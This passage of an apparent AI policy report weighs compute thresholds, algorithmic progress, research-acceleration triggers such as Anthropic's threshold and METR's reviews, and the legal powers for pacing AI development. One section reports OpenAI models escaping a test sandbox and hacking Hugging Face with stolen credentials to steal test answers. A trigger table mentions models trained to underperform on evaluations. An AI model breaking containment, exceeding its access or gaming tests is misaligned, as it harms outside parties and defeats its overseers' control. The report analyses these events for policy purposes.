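The last argument is that companies already hold the information a regulator needs and have begun to share it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The June order and the Accord followed within five months, while Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants companies to lead on safety and warns that emergency legislation would make the US lose its advantage over China.

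Companies have also shown some willingness to slow down. In late September OpenAI delayed its newest model over its researchers' safety concerns. Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", and that OpenAI needed the government's help with international coordination. Anthropic later postponed a training run by six weeks. Both decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible, though six weeks is short compared with the one or two years that Amodei wants.

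Voluntary schemes provide less information than their supporters suggest. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see the findings. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's agreement with CAISI shows that it is willing to cooperate in other ways, but it can choose which ones.

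Internal checks also work only if executives act on them. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A law could require audits and send the results to the government without limiting anyone's compute, and the Accord leaves room for such a law. The law would help less if an audit found a serious danger and the company refused to stop training because its competitors hadn't stopped.

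## Whether compute still measures danger

Opponents of mandatory limits often add that compute is a poor measure of risk, and many supporters of regulation partly agree. In a well-known 2024 critique, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called training-compute thresholds short-sighted because they assume a stable relationship between a model's training compute and what it can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that risk does not rise consistently with training compute, and that part of a model's ability comes from how people run it after training.

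*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that nearly every major law on advanced AI, in force or in draft, was based on the assumption that companies improve their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. But leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and good training text was running short. They were turning to "reasoning" models, which use more compute to work out each answer. If the trend continued, regulators would be watching the wrong quantity, and many more companies might catch up with the leaders.

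Events since then support only part of this. The largest training runs kept growing, and ownership of AI compute became more concentrated, as Caputo had said it might if companies found new ways to turn compute into capability. But the size of a single training run has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, only months after that model appeared and with less training compute. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which was below even the EU's threshold.

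### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* cites published estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues cite a fall of two-thirds a year in their treaty proposal, which is the bottom of that range.

Most of these estimates come from records of past models' training compute, release dates and some measure of their capability. One method is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through those models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025. Each level gave a different rate. The median was 16 times a year, while an average using the author's subjective weights was about 60. The top of the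 published range therefore depends on how one author averaged the results, and the author's forecast for the following year was lower, at about 20.

The other method fits a single equation relating compute, capability and time across all the models. Ho and colleagues applied it in 2024 to data from 2012 to 2023 and found a factor of 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a factor of 6 with its main model and 20 with a different statistical fit. Its check, which looked directly at models that matched earlier ones with less compute, gave a central estimate of 10.

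The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The factor of 3 describes pre-training up to 2023, whereas the later studies include some of the gains from post-training, such as teaching models to reason. The data are also limited, since companies seldom publish their training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that one pair would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

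Distillation also makes compute figures harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the reduction looks like algorithmic progress. Aguirre's counting rule would remove this apparent reduction, but the European Commission's would not.

The best guess in Epoch AI's analysis is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The table shows how different rates would change the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

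| Annual reduction | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the low rate, it would take a little over two years for a model below the EU's compute threshold to match one that falls under the California and New York laws today. At the high rate, it would take seven months. The three-year figure for the high rate is hard to believe, because a single H100 could do that much computing in two weeks. The figure is probably more useful as evidence that such a rate cannot last than as a forecast.

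### Whether progress would continue under a cap

Companies were also using more compute every year during the period these rates describe, and the two trends may be connected. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations by experiment. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older network design it replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain exceeds a factor of 20,000. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

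Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come from using about four times more compute each year. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test better data or post-training, and these may explain why capabilities kept improving recently even when training compute grew little.

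If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, a cap on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, and the cap would stay effective for longer than the table suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. However, the paper also notes that researchers facing a long-term limit might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has observed leading companies under such a limit, so past data cannot show which effect would be stronger.

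### More compute for each answer

A company can improve a finished model's answers without training it again, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb: each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal compute for each answer. The model would perform roughly like one trained with

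10^24 × 10^(0.7 × 4) ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

On paper it would still be a tenth of the size at which the EU's duties begin.

Many methods of using inference compute stop improving results beyond some point, and raising that point takes research. But companies have made quick progress on this. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest for problems with checkable answers and for work that takes people a long time, such as mathematics and programming. That probably includes much AI research.

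A legislator could add inference compute to the training total, but then a model's status would depend on its use. The same model might be below the threshold for one question and above it for the next. Ord instead suggests a two-part threshold that would cover any model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that was trained to benefit from heavy inference. This would cover more of the relevant models, but the line would be less clear.

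Inference scaling makes hardware controls more useful in one respect. If a model needs 100 times more compute per answer to be dangerous, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Thirteen H100s could still hold the trillion-parameter model in MIRI's example, but a thief could do far less with them. Dangerous use might then require large clusters, which inspectors are more likely to find.

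Companies can also use heavy inference during training. They run a model for a long time on each problem, train a successor to reach the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, by teaching a network to predict the moves chosen by a long search. Ord thinks the method could lead to explosive growth in capabilities if it works for general models. The Commission's rule on synthetic data and New York's on reinforcement learning would count some of this compute. But Ansari found that none of the EU, US and UK regimes attached any duty to inference after training.

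### Training across many sites

Distributed training poses a different problem, because the developer still uses a lot of compute but regulators may not see it. Large training runs have usually needed thousands of closely connected chips in one place. Newer methods let separate sites train a model together with much less communication, so each site's power use and data traffic can look like ordinary computing. *The Closing Window* notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. One group reported in 2026 that it had trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

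Algorithmic progress makes it harder to police training that is split across many small clusters. Today, about 500 clusters of 16 H100s would need a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and no efficiency lost by splitting the work. Coordinating that many sites in secret would be difficult. After three years of algorithmic progress at the lowest published rate, 18 such clusters could train an equally capable model in the same time.

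Tighter identity checks by cloud providers might not help, because lawmakers have tied those checks to compute too. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that California's SB 1047 would have required a check only when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider limiting the speed of connections between chips, or the number of chips that can work together. They expect modest benefits and would use such limits only while also tracking total compute over time. A government could also reduce the permitted size or memory of unmonitored clusters, but it would then have to inspect many more owners.

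### Controls on running models

In a September 2026 paper, Ansari examines what a regulator could use once training compute is no longer enough. The paper uses product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to classify 20 measures that act on inference.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers, limiting their rate of use, filtering outputs, suspending access |
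| Two to three years away | 2 | Classifying work by which parts of a model it activates; proof from secure hardware that a particular model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a model produced an output; a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy and cost of each request for regulatory purposes |

"Deployable" here means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. A regulator might still be unable to trust the results. For example, providers count tokens to bill customers, but an outside party may not check the count. The ratings also involve judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the measures and agreed exactly on five.

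The measures work best against ordinary customers. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. When a state runs the model itself, none is adequate and 17 are plainly inadequate. Someone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it, and a person running an openly available model at home has no provider to keep records or suspend access.

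This is a serious weakness for overseeing automated AI research, where the company that runs the model is also its user. Token counts and rate limits could show how much inference a company devotes to research, but only if the company reports honestly or an auditor can inspect its systems. Checking individual requests also intrudes on customers' privacy much more than checking a training run.

### Ways to repair a threshold

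The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission do this, and the revoked American executive order gave the Commerce Department a similar power. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could let an agency change a threshold before taking public comments. If a government reviewed its threshold only every two years, the threshold could be 9 times too high by the next review at the lowest published rate of algorithmic progress, and 3,600 times too high at the highest.

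A law could instead adjust for progress automatically by using "effective compute", which multiplies the actual FLOP by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Heim and Koessler call this highly promising, but Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate it. Two years after the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 9 × 10^25 at the lowest rate of efficiency gain and 3.6 × 10^28 at the highest, so companies would have a strong incentive to dispute how the gain is calculated. A cruder option is to set the threshold lower from the start as a safety buffer, since Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements after training can be worth 5 to 30 times more training compute.

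Lowering a compute threshold would cover more models, and the existing thresholds are already expected to cover many more as companies expand. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. In May 2026, the counts were about 18 and 3, respectively.

A threshold relative to the frontier could keep the number of covered models manageable. A law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. The threshold would rise as the largest runs grow, which suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest and least understood models. But it would do little to keep a known danger out of reach. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year while the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third, a dangerous capability that requires exactly the threshold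 amount of compute today would require only a twelfth of the threshold next year.

Capability tests address the danger more directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is a step further removed from risk than capabilities are. Testers can also give a model tools and plenty of time to reason, which shows the effect of inference scaling that training FLOP leaves out. But a regulator still needs a way to decide which models to test. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, yet Caputo expects the compute figure to matter more in practice because the office responsible has limited staff. Heim and Koessler think the argument over which kind of threshold is better is misguided, since tests can supplement compute.

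Limits on R&D compute would target the algorithmic discoveries that weaken compute thresholds. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI piece by a University of Chicago research team, found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances. If that remains true, restricting experiments would slow such discoveries. A yearly R&D cap would also cover inference that a company uses for its own research. However, the evidence comes from a literature review and small-scale tests, and a cap would do less to slow improvements that come mainly from better data.

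Some governments might go further and restrict the research itself, as the MIRI agreement would. *The Closing Window* concludes that they would probably have to do so to restrain AI for more than a few months. Rules for human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

### What each position has to concede

If compute no longer measures danger well, supporters of monitoring have the least to concede, because a badly placed registration threshold often causes no more than some unnecessary paperwork, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) observes. But monitoring would also miss a dangerous model below the threshold. Its supporters therefore need a second way to bring models under the rules, and some information about how companies use inference internally.

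Those who want to slow AI development cannot say how long limits on compute would delay it. At published rates of progress, better methods would make up for a tenfold cut in training compute in seven months to about two years, unless the limits also slowed the search for those methods. A cap on R&D compute could slow that search, so the case for it is stronger than the case for a cap on training runs alone.

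No fixed compute threshold can sustain a halt lasting decades, which is a problem for supporters of strict limits. A bill that fixes the threshold at 10^25 FLOP can therefore only be temporary. The MIRI paper acknowledges this problem and proposes restricting research for that reason.

Opponents of mandatory limits can cite all of this evidence against a training cap, but it does not show that waiting is safe. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper every year, they will reach companies and countries that never signed the White House Accord, and a later government will have fewer ways to stop them.

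## What should trigger a move up or down a tier

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a government needs evidence other than compute to decide when to move from monitoring to limits, or from limits to a halt. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists three possible reasons for a slowdown: signs that AI could cause a catastrophe, widespread job losses, and AI software that improves itself faster than society can adapt. Possible triggers differ in how early they give warning, how easily someone can distort them, and who could measure them.

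| Trigger | When it gives warning | How someone could distort it | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | After training, ideally before internal use | Train a model to underperform | Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models |
| Speed of AI-assisted research | Early for productivity, later for test scores | Biased self-reports, a convenient baseline | Embedded evaluators |
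| Share of compute used internally | Early, but ambiguous | Label research as customer work | Auditors with usage records |
| Serious incidents | After harm or a near miss | Conceal an incident, or stage one | Victims, developers, a regulator that receives reports |
| Harm to employment | Late | Dispute the cause | Statistical agencies |
| A rival's conduct | Depends on intelligence | Secrecy, bluffing, exaggeration at home | Intelligence agencies |

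A company has to train a model before anyone can test its capabilities, and capability tests are less ready for official use than compute thresholds. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to setting a compute threshold, but think capability thresholds still need significant work.

The speed of research can give earlier warning. For a software-driven surge, Calero sees no single best indicator and would combine several: how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, what share of compute a company devotes to AI working on its own research, and how fast scores rise on a broad index such as Epoch AI's. (Calero expects a feedback loop through better chips to be easier to catch, because hardware takes longer to build.)

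Productivity should be the first of these indicators to change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a simple model of why. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and faster research improves only the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

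In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast but speeds up total progress by only 20% to 30%. A regulator who could measure productivity would therefore notice the doubling well before it was obvious in test scores.

Unfortunately, productivity is hard to measure. One way is to compare developers working with and without AI. When METR (2026) updated an experiment of this kind in February, some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, so the result probably underestimated AI's effect on productivity. Surveys have other weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

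An auditor can more easily check the share of compute a company uses for internal research, but that figure can be misleading. If a company doubles its fleet and cuts that share from 50% to 40%, its research compute still grows by 60%. A trigger would also have to include the absolute amount.

Job losses are a poor reason to restrict research, because they appear only after businesses have adopted a model. Calero would instead use them to trigger a tax on running AI that rises with the system's capability. The government would impose it only if economic data showed AI replacing workers instead of making them more productive. If replacement depended on how much AI businesses used rather than how capable it was, a flat tax would work better. Businesses could avoid either tax by switching to models they can download and run themselves, which limits how high the rate could go.

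A rival's conduct can be a reason to move in either direction. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US could match any Chinese regulation with similar rules, and accept more risk if China accelerated. But anyone who dislikes the limits would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

### Automated Coder as a starting point

Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that the government should slow companies aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which they describe as the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. This timing fits their view that extra time is most valuable late in the process.

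The members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030, which partly explains why they disagreed in August about whether to act immediately. Some thought immediate, aggressive pacing was clearly good on balance, while others thought it was neutral or slightly good. Starting early gives more time before Automated Coder and less after it, so its value depends on whether the risk is greater before or after.

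Waiting for the milestone also carries risks, because the government might change its mind, or companies might pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that they have reached this one. Starting early would also set a precedent and give officials practice. All the members therefore supported trying a moderate form of pacing immediately.

Automated Coder would be awkward to write into law because it depends on a choice that no company will ever have to make, so assessors would have to estimate what a company would choose.

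### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, includes a trigger based on the speed of research. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the trigger has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

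In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

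METR published the results of a longer investigation on the same day. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of Epoch AI's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

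Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* two reasons METR might have overstated the change. The acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A regulator without access to unreleased models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

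With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, whether limits apply depends on who has to prove what. They would not yet apply if the law required evaluators to be 95% sure that progress had doubled, but they would already apply if the company had to prove that it had not. If the law used the central estimate, the decision would depend on a difference of 0.1.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to establish. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently because scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models. A new training method can thus double the pace of progress even if people do all the research. METR had reasons for attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but the public cannot check them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted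 most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details would risk showing other developers how to go faster. A government that used such evidence as a trigger would face the same problem, and would probably have to let officials and judges see it in private.

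In early November, Anthropic stated in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended them to declare the threshold met, based on progress it expected rather than progress it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, had already concluded from the published evidence that the company had met the threshold. In the amended documents, Anthropic also offered shares at a price that would value it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company selling shares has reasons both to disclose its risks and to advertise its rapid progress, which makes it a poor judge of whether it has met a threshold.

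A trigger that includes expected progress can give earlier warning, but in this case it also let Anthropic decide the timing. If the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to say so and finished training at least two more internal models in that time.

The threshold also lacked a firm consequence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the complaints of the critic Nathan Calvin, who objected that the third version of the policy had dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about the risks. A company that sets its own triggers can also change them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without defining detailed warning signs for the next level of risk, although it had promised in 2023 to do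 so first. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise.

METR's investigation also suggests that a company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while its engineers were still doing much of the valuable work. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If this were true of software engineers, they would produce only a twelfth as much without the AI. A company forced to choose would therefore keep the AI and fire the engineers as soon as the AI alone could produce more than that. Self-reports are weak evidence, however, and METR found that people still controlled the research.

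### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident in July tested a different kind of trigger. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that the models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that they ran with reduced safeguards in what should have been an isolated environment. They got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control* cites a Hugging Face co-founder as saying the company's network was attacked 17,000 times in a very short time.

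Hugging Face detected the intrusion in mid-July but learned only the following week that OpenAI's models were responsible. An incident trigger therefore needs a duty to report, since the victim may detect an intrusion without knowing who caused it.

Experts disagreed about what the attack meant. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that talk of an AI acting on its own distracted from the people who had switched off safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. A regulator could write a trigger without settling this dispute, because investigators can establish whether a model under test entered an outside network without permission. The attack would not have set off a trigger based on damage. Amodei concedes that the economic harm was minimal,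 yet counts the attack as one of the two reasons to slow down.

The government's immediate response was mild. On 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The attack prompted calls for regulation and for other ways of testing leading models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*).

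OpenAI reviewed the incident itself, with outside advisers and oversight from its own safety committee. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to give independent researchers the complete records. In September, OpenAI and the other signatories of the White House Accord promised to prevent unintended hacking. None of these steps limited OpenAI's compute or training.

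In June, by contrast, the same administration had ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models on national security grounds, and it later lifted the restrictions. Officials intervened far more forcefully over who could use a model than they did when models attacked another company. Developers would struggle to predict from these two cases what would make the government act.

A government that waits for a worse incident may have fewer options. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up", in which leaders act only when AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. They would have to contain the emergency first and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute. If they couldn't reliably verify what chips were doing, they might have to shut many of them off.

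### Circuit-breakers and official discretion

Calero worries that a central body would decide too slowly and suggests two alternatives. A circuit-breaker would tighten the limits automatically when a measurement passed a fixed level. Or the government could write a schedule in advance, based on forecasts of AI progress, and follow it unless officials overrode it.

Circuit-breakers can produce many false alarms. Suppose a regulator checks three companies every month, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a dangerous acceleration. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

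1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 84%.

If the regulator also required a second, independent indicator with the same error rate to agree, this would fall to about 9%. But the regulator would miss more real accelerations. If each indicator detects 80% of them, both will detect the same one only 64% of the time. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, because the same flawed baseline or unusual model could affect both indicators.

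Official discretion can avoid some false alarms, but it takes time. METR's investigation took 11 weeks. A company moving at 1.9 times the old speed would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 21 weeks.

Companies would lobby over a circuit-breaker's threshold and baseline while the government wrote the rule, and afterwards they would have a reason to distort the measurements. If officials had discretion instead, companies could lobby before every decision. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access, and Anthropic had a contractual say over what the public could read. An evaluator whose findings could trigger legal limits would need a right to access and the freedom to show officials everything.

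Officials might also use the power too readily. Calero compares it to a hammer that a government might reach for when another tool would work better. That risk is a reason to wait before creating the power. But a weak limit introduced early might be easier to accept, and the government could tighten or relax it as evidence came in.

A combination would avoid the worst faults of each. A circuit-breaker could impose a mild, temporary restriction, such as a two-week ban on using a new model for research while evaluators examine it, and officials would have to approve anything longer. The company could appeal, but the ban would stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise every company would appeal to gain time. A short deadline for the decision would limit the harm from a mistake.

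The legal standard for moving up a tier matters as much as the procedure. METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk even though they had plausibly crossed the threshold, so similar evidence would be unlikely to meet a standard such as the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk".

### Conditions for loosening the limits

Far fewer authors have worked out how limits should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up the question for an agreement in which China and the NATO countries cap the compute used for training. The parties would loosen the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and Finke calls whatever permits a step a "relaxation condition". A good condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has passed, leave no doubt about whether the parties have met it, respect national sovereignty and have a successful precedent.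 Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, and rates seven approaches:

| Approach | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A single worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
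| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check but has little to do with safety, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. An absence of incidents is weak evidence that limits can be loosened, because it shows only that AI was safe under the restrictions. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. Slow progress would also be a weak reason to loosen limits, since a successful limit slows progress. If the government lifted the limit as soon as the speed of progress fell below the trigger, companies could accelerate and set it off again.

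Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only approach that Finke rates high for accuracy. However, it is hard to decide what counts as progress. Governments could ask a council of experts for an overall estimate of the risk, but they might not share the council's priorities. They could instead agree on specific problems for researchers to solve, or require a capable model to withstand determined attempts to misuse it.

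Finke describes how easily this last kind of test can mislead. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make one system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

Arms control offers only partial guidance. The treaties Finke surveys mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave, and none states what achievement would make the treaty unnecessary. Finke considers START, the 1991 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union to reduce their nuclear forces, perhaps the closest precedent. It was to last 15 years, with a possible five-year extension, and either side could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed long before the 15 years were up, and the US and Russia negotiated new treaties.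 They extended the last of these, New START, shortly before it was due to expire, but Russia later suspended its participation and the treaty has now ended.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the relaxation conditions. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

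A member could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should let members respond before the outsider overtook them.

This recommendation postpones the hardest decision, and Finke doesn't rate the approach for accuracy, the most important criterion. Five years is also a long time to keep the same cap. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a run at the cap would achieve by the end what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Unless the parties kept lowering the cap, the agreement would become much looser without anyone deciding that this was safe.

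The default also favours whoever wants the limits to end. Under Finke's plan, an extension requires agreement, so a country eager to resume development and exploit any overhang could refuse. The parties could reverse the default by keeping the limits until everyone agreed to relax them, but a government with no acceptable way out might cheat or decline to sign.

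## The legal powers for moving between tiers

A trigger for moving between tiers is useful only if someone has the legal authority to act on it. The US federal government has broad powers over chip exports and some power to demand information from American developers, but no statute clearly lets it ration their compute.

| Step | American power available now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports on training runs | Information powers in the Defense Production Act | Companies may argue that the Act covers only the defence industry |
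| Let companies agree on common limits | Voluntary agreements under the same Act | Every company has to consent |
| Restrict foreign companies' compute | Export control law | Doubts about whether it covers rented compute |
| Cap American companies' research compute | None that mentions compute | Courts expect clear permission for a step this large |
| Suspend one dangerous project | No general power | Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act |
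| Halt all training above a fixed size | None | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still in committee |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. Under it, the President can offer loans to increase production, set up voluntary agreements with industry and make companies fill government orders first, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Presidents have since used it for Covid supplies, baby formula and California's gas and electricity. The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence, and lets the government demand information from businesses.

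Two administrations have applied the Act to AI companies or threatened to. Biden used its information powers to impose the reporting duties in his 2023 order. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models for unrestricted military use. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to force a company to make a product it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the Act's reach depended entirely on what the government demanded. No court ruled on the question, because the administration apparently dropped the threat within days. It instead declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, which according to Lawfare went beyond what a different statute allows.

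The government has used the Act to make industries produce less, but it did so in wartime, to save materials. During the Korean War, officials rationed steel, copper and aluminium, which cut car production, and a 1951 order stopped the manufacture of colour television sets.

The best argument that the Act could restrain AI developers relies on the same allocation power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that private companies would have too little left for the largest training runs. This would in practice ban private companies from those runs, but only as a side effect of a huge government project, which is not what supporters of a slowdown want.

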